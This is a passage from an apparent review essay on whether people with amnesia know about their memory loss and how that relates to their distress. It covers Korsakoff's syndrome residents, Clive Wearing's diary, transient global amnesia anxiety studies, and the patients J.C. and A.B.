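Residents who had lived in the homes longer tended to have better awareness in the network. Fidder and colleagues suggest that these residents may have become more aware of their limitations by repeatedly facing them. Alternatively, nurses who have known a resident for years may stop noticing some impairments, which would narrow the gap between the nurse's and the resident's ratings without any change in the resident. The least aware residents may also have left or died sooner. The average stay did not rise or fall steadily with the severity of unawareness. It was 6.6 years in the mild group, 7.6 in the moderate group and 5.9 in the severe group.

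Studies that follow the same people over time are more informative. Gerridzen and colleagues cite one in which patients on a specialised psychiatric ward had an average discrepancy score of 29.6 before treatment and 29.9 afterwards. On average, these patients had learned almost nothing about their own limitations, although some may have improved while others got worse.

More recently, in *Validity and Sensitivity to Change of a Self‐Report Quality of Life Measure*, Rensen, de Waal-Gordijn and Kessels (2025) gave 116 patients in long-term care a quality of life questionnaire written for people with Korsakoff's syndrome. Carers completed a matching version. Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with their overall cognitive or memory scores, so those with worse memories did not rate their quality of life noticeably lower.

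Rensen and colleagues repeated the questionnaire with 58 patients after about five months. Carers saw improvement in five of the ten areas, including autonomy and feeling at home, while the patients reported no significant change in any. The patients may have forgotten how things were before, or the carers may have wanted to see progress. Rensen and colleagues did not measure awareness, and they excluded people with active major depression, so their results can't show whether patients become unhappier as they learn about their condition.

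### Distress that unawareness causes

In the full sample, patients rated their lives worse than their carers did on social isolation, feeling at home, autonomy and negative moods. On scales from 0 to 3, where higher scores mean a better life, patients gave 1.5 for social isolation and carers gave 2.0. For feeling at home, patients gave 2.0 and carers gave 2.3. In the earlier Dutch sample, by contrast, residents rated their abilities far more positively than nurses did. People with Korsakoff's syndrome evidently don't answer every question positively, so a general tendency to do so is a somewhat less likely explanation of the link between unawareness and life satisfaction.

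Autonomy and feeling at home are also the aspects of quality of life that unawareness would be expected to harm. A man who believes he can cook, drive and manage his money will see no good reason why he isn't allowed to go home. In *Development and preliminary evaluation of the QUALIKO*, ten Klooster, Rensen and colleagues (2020) write that such patients can become frustrated, suspicious, angry and aggressive because they don't fully understand why they can't live independently. The paper cites an earlier comparison in which Korsakoff patients had a better overall quality of life than people with dementia but felt less at home in their nursing homes.

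The conflict is often about small things. A nurse interviewed by van Dorst and colleagues imitated a patient who regularly complained, "Who decides that I have to get out of bed right now?" and added that he was a grown man. For *Caregivers’ perspectives on good care for nursing home residents with Korsakoff syndrome*, Gerridzen, Hertogh and colleagues (2021) interviewed twelve carers, who described similar daily struggles. One spoke of a resident who had not showered for a year and allowed no contact. The home obtained a court's permission to move him, and police and an ambulance crew took him to a closed ward. Someone who thinks he is well could easily find such treatment outrageous.

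The group data support this account only weakly. Agitation was slightly higher in the less aware residents, as the table shows, but the differences were not statistically significant. *Behavioural effects of light intervention in people with Korsakoff Syndrome* attributes frequent agitation and aggression to patients' failure to understand their need for care, but frontal damage and living with other patients could also contribute. A questionnaire about the past month may miss a link between unawareness and agitation, because an unaware resident might be angry only when someone stops him from doing what he wants. Still, the carers' accounts provide a plausible mechanism and concrete examples, so at least some of this distress probably comes from unawareness.

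Patients in this position are upset about being confined and overruled, not about having amnesia. Better insight might ease their anger by helping them understand the restrictions, but it could also make them grieve for their lost independence. Carers face a similar dilemma every day. *Impaired awareness in people with Alzheimer's Disease, Huntington's Disease and Korsakoff's Syndrome* (2026) reports that 28 carers in focus groups described balancing between going along with a resident's view and setting boundaries, and found it hard to judge which worked best.

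## Clive Wearing: repeated awakening without lasting knowledge

Clive Wearing's amnesia was at least as severe as E.P.'s, but he was often terrified. He was an English musician who edited the works of the Renaissance composer Orlandus Lassus and trained the chorus of the London Sinfonietta. In March 1985, when he was 46, he developed a headache that local doctors mistook for flu. His wife, Deborah Wearing, recalled in Radiolab's *Clive* (2010) that by the fifth day he didn't know her name or his own address. He had herpes simplex encephalitis, and by the time doctors diagnosed it, he could remember a new experience for only a few seconds.

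He also lost nearly all memory of his earlier life and much of his general knowledge. In *The Abyss* (2007), the neurologist Oliver Sacks reports that he asked Wearing to name every composer he knew, and Wearing named six. But he could still sight-read, play the organ and conduct his old choir.

### The diary

Wearing's diary began as a memory aid. Deborah told Radiolab that she and the hospital staff put it by his bed, wrote down where he was, and encouraged him to add to it. He used it almost entirely to record waking up. In one series of entries, he wrote that he was "properly awake" at 2:10 p.m., "finally awake" at 2:14 and "completely awake" at 2:35. He checked his watch to note the exact time of each awakening.

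When he noticed an earlier entry, he usually denied it or crossed it out. In an entry that Sacks quotes, he wrote that he had first woken at 9:40 p.m., "despite my previous claims", and then crossed that out too. He soon filled hundreds of nearly identical pages, and was still keeping a diary when Sacks visited him in 2005. In a teaching video from Macmillan, Deborah describes him looking at an entry he had made two minutes before and insisting that he hadn't been awake then. In a 1986 film, she asks him about an entry. He recognises his handwriting but says he knows nothing about the entry, and he becomes angry when she presses him.

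### What he knew from moment to moment

We can reconstruct Wearing's reasoning from the entries. He was awake and could see the room, but when he searched for any earlier experience, he found none. People who have been awake for hours can normally remember some of that time, so he concluded that he must have been unconscious until then. He was right that he had no past experience to draw on, but he overlooked the possibility that he had been awake and had forgotten it.

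The crossings-out are good evidence that Wearing had no lasting knowledge of his amnesia. A man who believed he had a memory disorder would recognise his own handwriting in the earlier entry and realise he had forgotten writing it. Sacks points out that people with amnesia can often make such inferences, for example from an empty coffee cup or the face of someone who has heard the same remark six times. Wearing saw evidence like this many times a day and rejected it.

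He did seem to know that he had been ill for a long time. In 1990 he asked a psychologist to imagine "one night five years long", which was the correct length. In a later recording he said 20 years. *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) quotes a diary entry in which he wrote that "this illness has been like death till now". Perhaps he had slowly learned that he was ill, or perhaps he worked out how long from a date he had just seen. Either way, he explained the missing years as unconsciousness.

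He could also follow the correct explanation for a moment. In the 1986 film, Deborah told him that everything he experienced was fading away, and he put it in his own words, saying, "It's not registering." Shortly before, he had refused to accept that he had been conscious. He argued that a person has to be connected with something to be conscious of it, and he hadn't been. The disagreement was partly about what "conscious" means. He could apparently accept that his brain had failed to store events while denying that he had lived through them.

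### Distress in the early years

The clinical publications are most useful for documenting Wearing's constant belief that he has just woken up, which Barbara Wilson, Moscovitch and colleagues describe in *Living With Amnesia*. Wilson, a neuropsychologist, studied him for many years, and by the mid-1990s her group had found that this preoccupation had lasted more than nine years. However, a persistent belief is not a measure of mood. The psychologist who saw Wearing in 1990 recorded his words verbatim, including his statement that he had concluded that he was dead. Sacks, who quotes the record, thought it captured a grim mood.

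Recordings show the distress more directly. Radiolab broadcast three messages that Wearing left on Deborah's answering machine within 25 minutes. He says he doesn't know anybody there and has no idea what has been going on, and he begs her to come. She might have visited him that day. Nobody was interviewing him when he made these calls, so his distress was not a reaction to questions about his memory. The film clips are weaker evidence of how he usually felt, because film-makers choose which moments to include.

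Deborah observed him closely and regularly, including when no clinician or camera was present. In the 1986 film she called his state "a never-ending agony", and in her 2005 memoir, *Forever Today*, she wrote that he was terrified all the time and would run to her sobbing. But she was describing a husband she loved, and he may have been at his most emotional when she arrived or left.

According to Sacks, Wearing was mainly bewildered at first. He once held a chocolate in his palm, repeatedly covered and uncovered it, and insisted each time that it was new. Within months he was desperate, and he later became deeply depressed as he realised, in brief moments that he immediately forgot, that his former life was over. If this is right, he sometimes understood what his loss meant for his life but could not retain that understanding. However, Sacks first met him in 2005, so his description of these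 years is an interpretation of other people's accounts.

Horgan (2025), in *Oliver Sacks Fudged Facts. Does That Bother Me?*, discusses a report by the journalist Rachel Aviv that Sacks made up details in his stories about patients. *The Lies and Falsifications of Oliver Sacks* reports that he admitted in his journal that some details were "pure fabrications". It names two books, *Awakenings* and *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat*, but not the essay on Wearing. The recordings and Deborah's interviews support the main facts about Wearing, but Sacks's inferences about Wearing's private thoughts deserve less confidence.

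### Change after 1992

Wearing spent six and a half years in a room on a chronic psychiatric unit and never learned to recognise it as his own. In 1992, after a long effort by Deborah, he moved to a small country home for people with brain injuries. Staff there took him off most of his heavy tranquillisers, and he seemed to enjoy walks around the village. Deborah told Sacks that for the first eight or nine years he was calmer and sometimes jolly, but still had angry outbursts and spent most of his time alone in his room. After that he gradually became more sociable and talkative.

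Sacks expected to meet the haunted man from the film and was surprised by a "dapper, bubbling figure". But Wearing still had moments of distress. In a supermarket, when the two men briefly lost sight of Deborah, he suddenly announced that he was conscious now and had not seen a human being for thirty years, and he looked angry and distressed. The staff called these outbursts his "deads" and counted them to judge his state of mind. Their count was more systematic than a general impression, but Sacks gives no figures.

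Wearing's memory was still profoundly impaired and he still had no stable understanding of his condition, so better memory or insight cannot easily explain the improvement. The new home, the change in medication and the stock of favourite topics he learned to talk about are more likely causes. Deborah wrote that these topics worked as stepping stones and let him engage with other people.

### Why the realisation kept its force

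People get used to bad news partly by remembering that they have already heard it. A widow may still be sad every morning when she thinks of her husband's death, but by the hundredth morning she already knows about it and has had time to work out what it means and how she will live. Wearing could not adjust in this way because each time he found that he had no past, the discovery was new to him. It could shock him as much as it had the day before. E.P.'s repeated shock at house prices is a milder example of the same thing.

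This argument explains why the distress didn't fade, but not why the discovery was distressing to begin with. It also needs a qualification, because people can adapt to something without consciously remembering it. E.P. grew comfortable with researchers he never recognised. Wearing learned the way to the dining room in his new home and unfastened his seat belt as the car approached the home, although he couldn't describe it. Deborah thought repetition had "slightly dulled" the pain of his complaint. Forgetting probably prevented him from consciously coming to terms with his situation but still allowed some slower, unconscious adjustment.

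Forgetting also cut the episodes short. Deborah would distract him as soon as he began to talk about being dead, and the mood did not seem to linger. After the outburst in the supermarket, he went back to the car and resumed a game of inventing phrases from number plates. Much of his long-term distress may therefore have consisted of short episodes, each new to him. If a three-minute episode came every ten minutes, he would be distressed for nearly a third of the day and remember none of it. In one recording he compares his illness to a night 20 years long and calls it "totally painless". A researcher who relied on Wearing's own account of the past would badly underestimate how much he had suffered.

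### Damage outside the hippocampus

The main rival explanation is that other brain damage caused both the strange belief and the distress. Larry Squire, who studied E.P., told Sacks that damage to the inner temporal lobes alone should produce a case like H.M.'s. He suggested that Wearing also had damage to the frontal lobes, the outer temporal lobes or the basal forebrain, a region near the base of the frontal lobes. Sacks also suspected frontal damage, because Wearing was impulsive and joked compulsively. Such damage could have made it harder for Wearing to reject an implausible explanation or control his anger.

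The contrast with H.M. supports this view. H.M. compared his state to waking from a dream, which sounds much like Wearing's experience, yet he was usually even-tempered, so a sense of having just woken is evidently not enough to cause terror. Wilson's group initially concluded that Wearing's belief was probably a delusion rather than a consequence of his amnesia. Wilson and two colleagues returned to the question in *Prominent and persistent loss of past awareness in amnesia* (2008), whose subtitle lists delusion, impaired consciousness and a coping strategy as possible explanations.

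Servais and colleagues provide newer evidence from three patients in Toulouse. All had severe anterograde amnesia and autoimmune encephalitis, in which the immune system attacks the brain. Their damage was concentrated in both hippocampi. Each repeatedly described something like Wearing's awakenings. The first, a man of 50, said he felt as if he had just woken up and that everything he perceived seemed new. The second, a man of 45 who forgot things within seconds or minutes, compared it to waking from "a three-minute nap" and said this had never happened to him before. The third, a woman of 54, felt she was "re-existing today".

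The first two patients thought the feeling of having just woken was odd, and doctors who examined them saw no delusions, so the feeling can occur without a delusion. Servais and colleagues suggest that it may arise when the brain fails to connect one moment of experience to the one before. This would make it a consequence of severe memory failure, although many people with severe amnesia never report it.

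Like Wearing, the woman did not question the feeling, and she was markedly anxious. The experience may be more frightening to people who believe they really have been unconscious, but her illness also caused epilepsy and an anxious, depressive syndrome, either of which could explain her fear. The second patient found the experience odd but still unpleasant, saying that he felt lost and couldn't believe what was happening to him. The damage extended beyond the hippocampus to the amygdala in all three patients, and in the first it also included part of the left frontal lobe and the insula, a region involved in emotion.

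Servais and colleagues' cases weaken the argument that Wearing needed unusually widespread damage to feel that he had just woken. They do much less to explain why he was so certain of it, or why it terrified him for years. Other damage may well have contributed to both. Transient global amnesia, a temporary attack of memory loss that can also make people anxious, lets researchers study the problem without permanent injuries like his.

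Wearing's mood changed within a single day, even though his brain damage stayed the same. When he conducted or played, he could follow the music from one bar to the next, and Deborah wrote that he seemed normal until it stopped. Conversation and games with number plates could also keep him cheerful. These activities probably helped by occupying his attention, so that he stopped searching for a past he could not find. Music and company are comforting in themselves, but that does not easily explain why a game with number plates worked.

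Wearing suffered for years without any lasting understanding that he had a memory disorder, so lasting distress does not require lasting insight. Much of his distress may have depended on briefly noticing that something was wrong with his memory, since he was calmer when something kept him from noticing. He probably felt some distress even without noticing this, because in his phone messages he mostly complained that he was among strangers and wanted his wife, which could frighten a person who noticed nothing wrong with their memory.

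## Transient global amnesia: anxiety without knowing what is wrong

In transient global amnesia, an otherwise healthy person becomes nearly as forgetful as Wearing for a few hours and then recovers. There are three to eight cases a year for every 100,000 people, and nobody knows the cause. Researchers can test patients during an attack and again after they recover. Many patients are anxious during the attack, although they don't realise that their memory has failed.

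### What happens in an attack

*An “Engram-Centric” Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias* describes a case from 1957. A 55-year-old schoolteacher from Brooklyn went to meet his daughter in a department store and excused himself. About 35 minutes later he was bewildered and asking where he was and where he was going. His daughter, a physician, noticed that he kept repeating the same questions and had forgotten recent events. His memory began to return that evening and was normal by the next day, apart from a gap for the hours he had been confused.

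His attack was typical. *Guideline “Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)” of the German Society of Neurology* (Sander, Bartsch and colleagues, 2023) reports that attacks last six to eight hours on average and that patients retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds. Patients often also lose memories from before the attack, such as what they did that morning. They stay alert and know who they are. *L’ictus amnésique idiopathique* (Viader, 2019) adds that reasoning, language and arithmetic remain intact. Some patients have driven a car, conducted an orchestra or performed surgery during an attack. Patients' memory returns gradually, but they never recover memories of the attack itself.

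*Transient Global Amnesia* (2022) notes that patients commonly ask "Where am I?" or "How did I get here?" Viader writes that each patient tends to ask the same few questions, which depend on the circumstances. One man had just brought home a basket of food and wanted to know where it came from. Another was at the bedside of his wife, who had died minutes earlier, and was about to phone their relatives. He seemed obsessed with the phone, which he had bought a few days before and didn't recognise. Patients repeat themselves because they forget the answers, but Viader thinks the questions also express anxiety.

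*Two attacks of transient global amnesia within a year* (Schakelaar, 2009), by a Dutch family doctor, gives one patient's own account, which is unusual because most patients remember nothing of an attack. The man was alone at his computer on a Saturday morning when he lost his sense of time and couldn't tell whether it was before or after the year 2000. He remembered wandering around the house and entering the kitchen without knowing what he wanted there. He felt lucid throughout, but only slowly realised that something was wrong. He later thought he had probably looked up the date and forgotten it at once.

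His account should be read with some caution. He doubted it himself, because colleagues who saw his second attack told him he had repeated himself without noticing. Sander and colleagues also list a patient's ability to describe an attack in detail as a reason to doubt the diagnosis. A neurologist who examined him after the second attack concluded only that his symptoms "could very well fit" the diagnosis.

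### Knowing that one is ill

Hainselin, Quinette and colleagues (2012), in *Awareness of disease state without explicit knowledge of memory failure*, studied what patients know and feel during an attack. They tested 20 patients in the acute phase, when the amnesia is at its worst, and 16 in the "peri-acute" phase, when memory has begun to recover. They tested another 16 the day after an attack, along with 14 healthy controls, and examined every patient again two months later. To measure explicit knowledge of the amnesia, they adapted a scale designed for people unaware of their paralysis. Patients also rated their own memory and completed questionnaires about their mood, their anxiety, and how worried they were and why.

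Patients in the acute phase knew that they were ill but could not identify the problem as amnesia, and they overestimated how well they would do on memory tests. They were more worried, more anxious and lower in mood than controls. Viader says that patients never complain about their memory during an attack, and he compares them to people with a paralysed left side who realise that they can't walk but not that they are paralysed. He prefers not to call this unawareness anosognosia, because Babinski's patients gave delusional explanations for their difficulties and these patients don't.

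Someone who forgets everything within three minutes can still know for hours that he is ill, probably because he keeps rediscovering it. Each time he wonders what day it is and can't answer, he has a new reason to think that something is wrong. Each realization would be brief but repeated many times an hour, much as Wearing kept discovering that he had no past. The uneasy feeling might also persist after he has forgotten the thought that caused it.

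Sander and colleagues describe patients as perplexed, or unable to make sense of their situation. Perplexity can be frightening because it leaves every explanation open, including very bad ones. One of Viader's patients saw white coats all around him in an emergency department and repeatedly asked whether he had had a stroke. His reasoning was sound, since a stroke would explain both the doctors and his feeling that something was wrong. But he was having a harmless attack that would pass within a day. Someone could tell him so, but he would soon forget and ask again.

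E.P. and many people with Korsakoff's syndrome also lack lasting knowledge of their amnesia, but they don't seem to feel ill. Hainselin and colleagues suggest that patients with transient global amnesia react to how suddenly and completely their memory fails. A woman whose memory worked at breakfast still expects at noon to remember what she ate, and is startled when she can't. E.P. had been amnesic for years, and his quiet routine rarely surprised him in this way. Unlike many people with Korsakoff's syndrome, patients with transient global amnesia don't confabulate, so they don't have false memories that could keep them from noticing the gap.

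### How anxious are they?

*Psychopathological factors, memory disorders and transient global amnesia* (Noël, Quinette and colleagues, 2008) provides the most detailed figures. The study compared 17 patients in the acute phase with 18 in the peri-acute phase and 26 healthy controls. During testing, participants rated how anxious they felt and chose between pairs of contrasting adjectives to describe their mood. Both scales measured current feelings, so patients could complete them without remembering the past week. The day after the attack, patients also reported how anxious they usually were and whether they had been depressed before it. Higher scores are worse on all four measures.

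| Average score | Acute phase | Peri-acute phase | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety when tested | 59.3 | 51.4 | 44.7 |
| Low mood when tested (maximum 56) | 23.9 | 16.9 | 10.8 |
| Usual anxiety | 44.2 | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Depression before the attack | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Patients in the acute phase were significantly more anxious than the controls and lower in mood. The typical patient's mood was somewhat worse than that of people classed as worried, who average 19.3 on the mood scale, compared with 34.4 for people classed as utterly depressed. The peri-acute patients scored in between and did not differ significantly from either group. All three groups were similar in their usual anxiety and earlier depression.

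The study doesn't show directly that anyone's anxiety fell as their memory returned, because Noël and colleagues tested different people in the two phases. The peri-acute patients had shorter attacks, averaging 3.7 hours against 7.6 in the other group, and patients with milder attacks may have been less upset from the start. The published statistics also imply that only 37 of the 61 participants completed the questionnaire on current anxiety, which further weakens the comparison.

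In *Memory and Resting‐State Connectivity in Acute Transient Global Amnesia*, El Otmani, Barbeau and colleagues (2026) followed 20 patients and 20 matched controls over three months. Patients were more anxious on the day of the attack than at later sessions, and the controls did not show the same change. The patients' usual anxiety was similar to the controls'. A permanently anxious personality can't explain the result, because it would have raised patients' scores at every session.

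### Judging single answers without knowing about the amnesia

In the same study, El Otmani and colleagues conclude that metamemory remains intact during an attack, which seems at first to contradict Hainselin and colleagues. They showed participants 40 pictures of animals in scenes, distracted them for a minute, then asked them to pick the picture they had seen from each of a series of pairs. After each choice, participants rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Patients did much worse than controls, but their confidence still tracked their accuracy.

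Two results support this. The first is a correlation between each person's average confidence and their overall score, which was 0.54 in patients and 0.79 in controls. On this scale, 0 means no relationship and 1 means that ranking people by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by score. Patients who remembered less therefore tended to be less confident overall, but the correlation doesn't show whether any one patient could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

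The other result comes closer to showing that. El Otmani and colleagues found that patients' accuracy differed significantly between the three levels of confidence. Some of this difference could still arise because patients with milder amnesia gave more of the confident answers. But Noël and colleagues found something similar with a different test. They asked participants whether they remembered each word they recognised, found it familiar or were guessing. Even when patients in the acute phase were right, they said they were guessing, so they seem to have known that they had no real memory of the word.

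Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient is sure of eight answers and gets seven right, and is unsure of the other 32 and gets 18 right. Her total of 25 out of 40 is not much better than the 20 she could expect from guessing. Her memory is poor, but her confidence is informative, because she is right 88% of the time when sure and 56% when unsure. To judge each answer, she only needs to notice whether the picture in front of her looks familiar.

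To conclude that she has amnesia, she would also have to remember being unsure 32 times, know that a healthy person would be sure far more often, and realise that her own memory was better yesterday. But she forgets her uncertainty within minutes, so if someone asks how good her memory is, she will probably rely on an outdated view of it, as people with Alzheimer's disease seem to. Patients can therefore judge single answers accurately, as El Otmani and colleagues found, yet overestimate their memory in general, as Hainselin and colleagues found.

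El Otmani and colleagues similarly suggest that patients don't realise they are failing to store new memories but can still tell whether they have retrieved one. This may also help explain earlier disagreements. El Otmani and colleagues cite a 1989 study of five patients by Hodges and Ward that reported preserved awareness of the memory problem. Researchers might get that result if they asked patients about a particular failure while it was happening.

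Patients' ability to judge single answers accurately might even add to their distress. A patient who realises that she doesn't know the date has evidence that something is wrong, whereas one who confidently gives the wrong date would have no reason to worry. This is a guess, because El Otmani and colleagues did not report whether patients with better judgement were more anxious.

### What causes the anxiety?

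Hainselin and colleagues report only that patients' anxiety and their sense that something was wrong occurred together. That sense may have caused the anxiety, but several other things could have too.

The anxiety may come from whatever happened just before the attack. Döhring, Schmuck and Bartsch (2014), in *Stress-related factors in the emergence of transient global amnesia with hippocampal lesions*, looked for triggers in 113 patients. About a fifth had experienced emotional stress immediately beforehand, such as a marital quarrel or a son's surgery. More than two-fifths had a physical trigger, such as heavy lifting or a swim in a lake. A person who has just quarrelled with her husband might still be upset an hour later, even if she has forgotten the quarrel.

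Emotional triggers do not seem to be the main cause of distress, because the type of trigger made no significant difference to how agitated patients were. Relatives and an investigator described 34.5% of all patients as restless or concerned, 18% as subdued and 11% as behaving normally, and could not clearly classify about a third. These categories are crude and could have missed a modest effect. Still, only four of the 17 acute patients in the study by Noël and colleagues had experienced a stressful event, which is too few to explain why almost all 17 showed a change in mood or anxiety.

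The behavioural figures also make it unclear how common distress is. Only about a third of patients in the study by Döhring and colleagues were visibly restless or concerned, whereas Noël and colleagues report changes in nearly everyone. Patients may feel worried without showing it, and some of the subdued ones may have been frightened. But 11% behaved normally, which suggests that an attack doesn't upset everybody.

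Bodily stress is another possible cause of the anxiety. *Serum cortisol levels in patients with a transient global amnesia* (2020) compared levels of the stress hormone cortisol in 21 patients during an attack and 31 shortly afterwards. Levels were higher during the attack, even after adjustment for the time of day, and lower the more time had passed since it began. Griebe, Ebert and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced cortisol secretion in acute transient global amnesia*, also found raised cortisol. Cortisol might help trigger the amnesia, or physical exertion might raise cortisol. Fear could also raise it, in which case the raised cortisol would be a result of the anxiety rather than its cause.

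Patients may also respond unusually strongly to stress. In an earlier study, *Stronger Pharmacological Cortisol Suppression and Anticipatory Cortisol Stress Response* (2015), Griebe and colleagues gave people who had previously had an attack a stressful test involving cold water and an audience. Their cortisol response while they waited for the test was stronger than normal. If their fear is also stronger, a mild sense that something is wrong might alarm them more than it would most people.

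The brain disturbance could also affect emotion directly. Noël and colleagues note that scans during attacks have often shown reduced blood flow or metabolism in the amygdala or the frontal lobes, which are involved in anxiety and depression. El Otmani and colleagues found a narrower disturbance, with weaker connections between regions that support memory and no consistent change in three other large networks, though 20 patients may be too few to detect one. Viader leaves open whether the anxiety is a direct effect of the disturbance or a reaction to losing the continuity of one's experience.

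Hospitals and relatives can add to the patient's alarm. Noël and colleagues advise staff to reassure the family as well, so that relatives don't make the patient more anxious. The controls in these studies were healthy volunteers who had not just arrived in an emergency department with a frightened husband or wife. A fairer comparison group would be people who come to the same department with another sudden but harmless problem and can remember what the doctor tells them. If they were just as anxious, the amnesia would not be needed to explain the distress. However, the setting isn't the only source of patients' unease. The schoolteacher was bewildered before he saw a doctor, and Schakelaar's patient realised something was wrong when he was alone at home.

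Distress might also worsen the memory loss. Among Noël and colleagues' 35 patients, those in a lower mood recognised fewer words, with correlations of about −0.4. The researchers take this as evidence that low mood impairs memory, but they combined the acute and peri-acute groups, and the acute patients had both worse memory and lower mood. This would produce a correlation even if mood and memory were unrelated within each group. Low mood may well make it harder to concentrate on a test, but it is very unlikely to explain a sudden and nearly complete loss of new memories.

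Nobody can predict who will have an attack, so researchers cannot measure patients' mood beforehand. Patients can describe their earlier mood only afterwards, and Noël and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may affect those answers. Later scores are not a perfect baseline either. A follow-up study, *Influence of patients’ emotional state on the recovery processes* (Noël, Quinette and colleagues, 2011), found that patients' current anxiety averaged 46.6 four months after the attack, close to the controls' 44.7. At one year it was 51.8, against 44.6 for controls. With only ten people in each group, the one-year difference could be due to chance, but some patients may also have been anxious about other things, including the possibility of another attack.

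Patients in the acute phase were distressed and did not know they had amnesia, which is strong evidence that people can be distressed without that knowledge. A vague sense that something is wrong seems to be enough to cause distress, though the evidence for this is weaker. Patients ask where they are, how they got there and whether they have had a stroke, which suggests they are trying to explain what is happening to them. In *Episodic Autobiographical Memory Impairment and Differences in Pronoun Use* (Becquet, Cogez and colleagues, 2021), five patients with transient global amnesia showed no more tendency than healthy people to feel detached from themselves or the world, so their unease probably doesn't come from a loss of identity.

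### When patients recognise the attack

If patients are frightened because they don't know what is wrong, a correct explanation should help. Schakelaar's patient had his second attack at work, about a year after the first, and recognised it immediately. He worked out from his age that it must be late 2008 or early 2009. He looked at the date on his screen and forgot it as soon as he turned away. He told one colleague that he had minor problems with his memory and postponed their meeting. He remembered being told after the first attack that it was nothing serious, and he was "less worried than the first time".

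This man knew more about his amnesia than most patients do during an attack, and this made him calmer. The timing of the reassurance probably mattered, because patients forget within minutes what a doctor tells them during an attack, but he had heard the explanation months earlier and could still recall it. However, his second attack lasted only about 20 minutes, and a shorter attack may be less frightening whatever the patient knows. He may also have been calmer simply because he had already been through one attack.

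Viader confirms that some patients remember an earlier attack and recognise the new one. But Sander and colleagues write that patients and relatives still find repeat attacks dramatic, so previous experience doesn't reliably prevent alarm. Researchers could compare the anxiety of patients who recognise a repeat attack with that of patients who don't. Only five of the 17 acute patients in Noël and colleagues' study had experienced a previous attack, too few for a useful comparison.

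*Transient Global Amnesia in a 60-year-old female with Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* describes another patient who knew about her memory loss and was apparently calm. She told her husband that she wasn't anxious about it, although he was worried. Her case is weak evidence because she had been confused for two days, and transient global amnesia by definition lasts less than 24 hours.

Once the attack is over, knowing that hours are missing from memory can also create a new worry. Viader writes that recovered patients often wonder how they behaved during those hours, and some fear that they did something strange or even wrong.

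## Patients who know their memory has failed: J.C., A.B. and recovery from brain injury

Some people with permanent amnesia, such as J.C. and A.B., know exactly what is wrong and live with that knowledge for decades. People having an attack of transient global amnesia, by contrast, feel for only a few hours that something is wrong and can't say what. If insight causes distress, patients like J.C. and A.B. should be among the most distressed. Both men became amnesic as adults, so they had a normal memory to lose, unlike H.C., who has had amnesia since infancy.

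### J.C.'s memory aids

J.C. was a 20-year-old student when an aneurysm (a weak spot in an artery wall) burst on the left side of his brain. When he entered rehabilitation, he reportedly couldn't remember anything from one minute to the next. Over ten years he built up a sophisticated system of external memory aids (anything outside the head that stores or prompts information, such as a diary or an alarm). *Coping with amnesia* (Wilson, J.C. and Hughes, 1997), which J.C. co-wrote, describes how the system developed, drawing on notes that he, his aunt and his clinical psychologist kept throughout.

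The system is good evidence that J.C. had lasting knowledge of his condition, since a man who thought his memory was normal would hardly spend years improving a system of reminders. Clive Wearing also had a written record, but he crossed out the entries, whereas J.C. relied on his. It is less clear how J.C. retained this knowledge. He may have learned it slowly through repetition, as K.C. learned a few facts about himself, and seeing his notes every day would also have reminded him why he needed them.

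This is a record of how J.C. coped. He kept refining his system of aids for years, so he can't have been too distressed to carry on. But people can work hard while they grieve, so his success with the aids doesn't show whether he was content, depressed or anxious.

### A.B.'s lost career

A.B. was a clinical psychologist. In September 1976, when he was 39, his heart stopped while he was jogging. He had seizures for up to two days and was in a coma for ten. Squire, Kim and colleagues (2020) report in *Neuropsychological and neuropathological observations of a long-studied case of memory impairment* that his IQ was still 119 and that his retrograde amnesia covered only about five years. But twelve minutes after hearing a short story, he could recall none of it, while healthy people recalled about six parts.

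In the first months he suffered from depression and agitation. He never returned to work, and Squire and colleagues write that he "struggled with the fact that he was disabled". His wife described him as pleasant but detached around other people. He took walks, sometimes stopped for coffee at a local shop and spent most of his time in his home office. He seemed to enjoy the memory tests, which he took for 24 years. His distress may have eased, but Squire and colleagues give no scores for his mood or awareness, and he may have enjoyed the tests while still being unhappy at home.

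A.B. must have had some lasting knowledge of his condition to struggle with it. As a psychologist, he presumably also understood what amnesia meant for his life. But his disability went beyond a bad memory. He walked with a rigid shuffle, moved slowly and had lost his career, which he would probably have grieved for whatever had ended it.

A.B.'s case also bears on E.P. and H.M., whose amygdala damage might have kept them calm however much they knew about their memory loss. His autopsy showed profound cell loss in the amygdala on both sides, yet he had been depressed, agitated and troubled by his disability, so amygdala damage evidently doesn't always prevent distress. However, islands of healthy cells survived, and the damage may have contributed to the detachment his wife noticed.

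A.B. may have had more insight than E.P. partly because his amnesia was less severe, which could have left him able to learn that he had it. Across five tests of new learning, A.B. scored about four standard deviations below normal and E.P. nearly eight.

### Does distress rise as insight returns?

Most people with brain injuries have milder memory problems than J.C. or A.B., but there are enough of them to study in groups. According to *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, between 76 and 97% of people with moderate to severe traumatic brain injury are at least partly unaware of their deficits soon after leaving acute care. Awareness tends to improve over the first year, although many patients never fully regain it. If knowing about their deficits distresses patients, their mood should worsen as their awareness returns.

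*Emotional Status in Relation to Metacognitive Self-Awareness and Level of Functional Disability* cites a 1993 study in which Godfrey and colleagues reported this pattern. They compared 24 people six months after a closed head injury (one that does not pierce the skull) with 19 people at one year and 23 at two to three years. The controls were 27 patients with orthopaedic injuries. At six months, the head-injured patients underreported their behavioural problems. The later groups had more insight and more emotional problems, and the researchers concluded that returning insight raises the risk of emotional problems.

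But each stage involved different people, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone's mood changed. Patients who recover well may lose touch with the clinic, which would leave a more troubled group at two or three years. By then many patients have also tried to go back to work and failed, which could both teach them about their deficits and depress them. The insight also concerned behaviour such as irritability, and people might react differently to learning about their temper than to learning about their memory.

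*Emotional Status* reports newer data from 60 patients at a rehabilitation hospital in Rome, an average of about five and a half months after a stroke, head injury or other brain damage. The researchers measured awareness with discrepancy scores based on relatives' ratings, and divided the aware patients by how disabled they were. Higher scores are worse.

| Average score | Low awareness (17 patients) | High awareness, milder disability (28) | High awareness, more severe disability (15) |
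|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (0–63) | 6.6 | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| Anxiety when tested (20–80) | 32.1 | 36.6 | 44.5 |
| Usual anxiety (20–80) | 32.4 | 40.9 | 44.7 |
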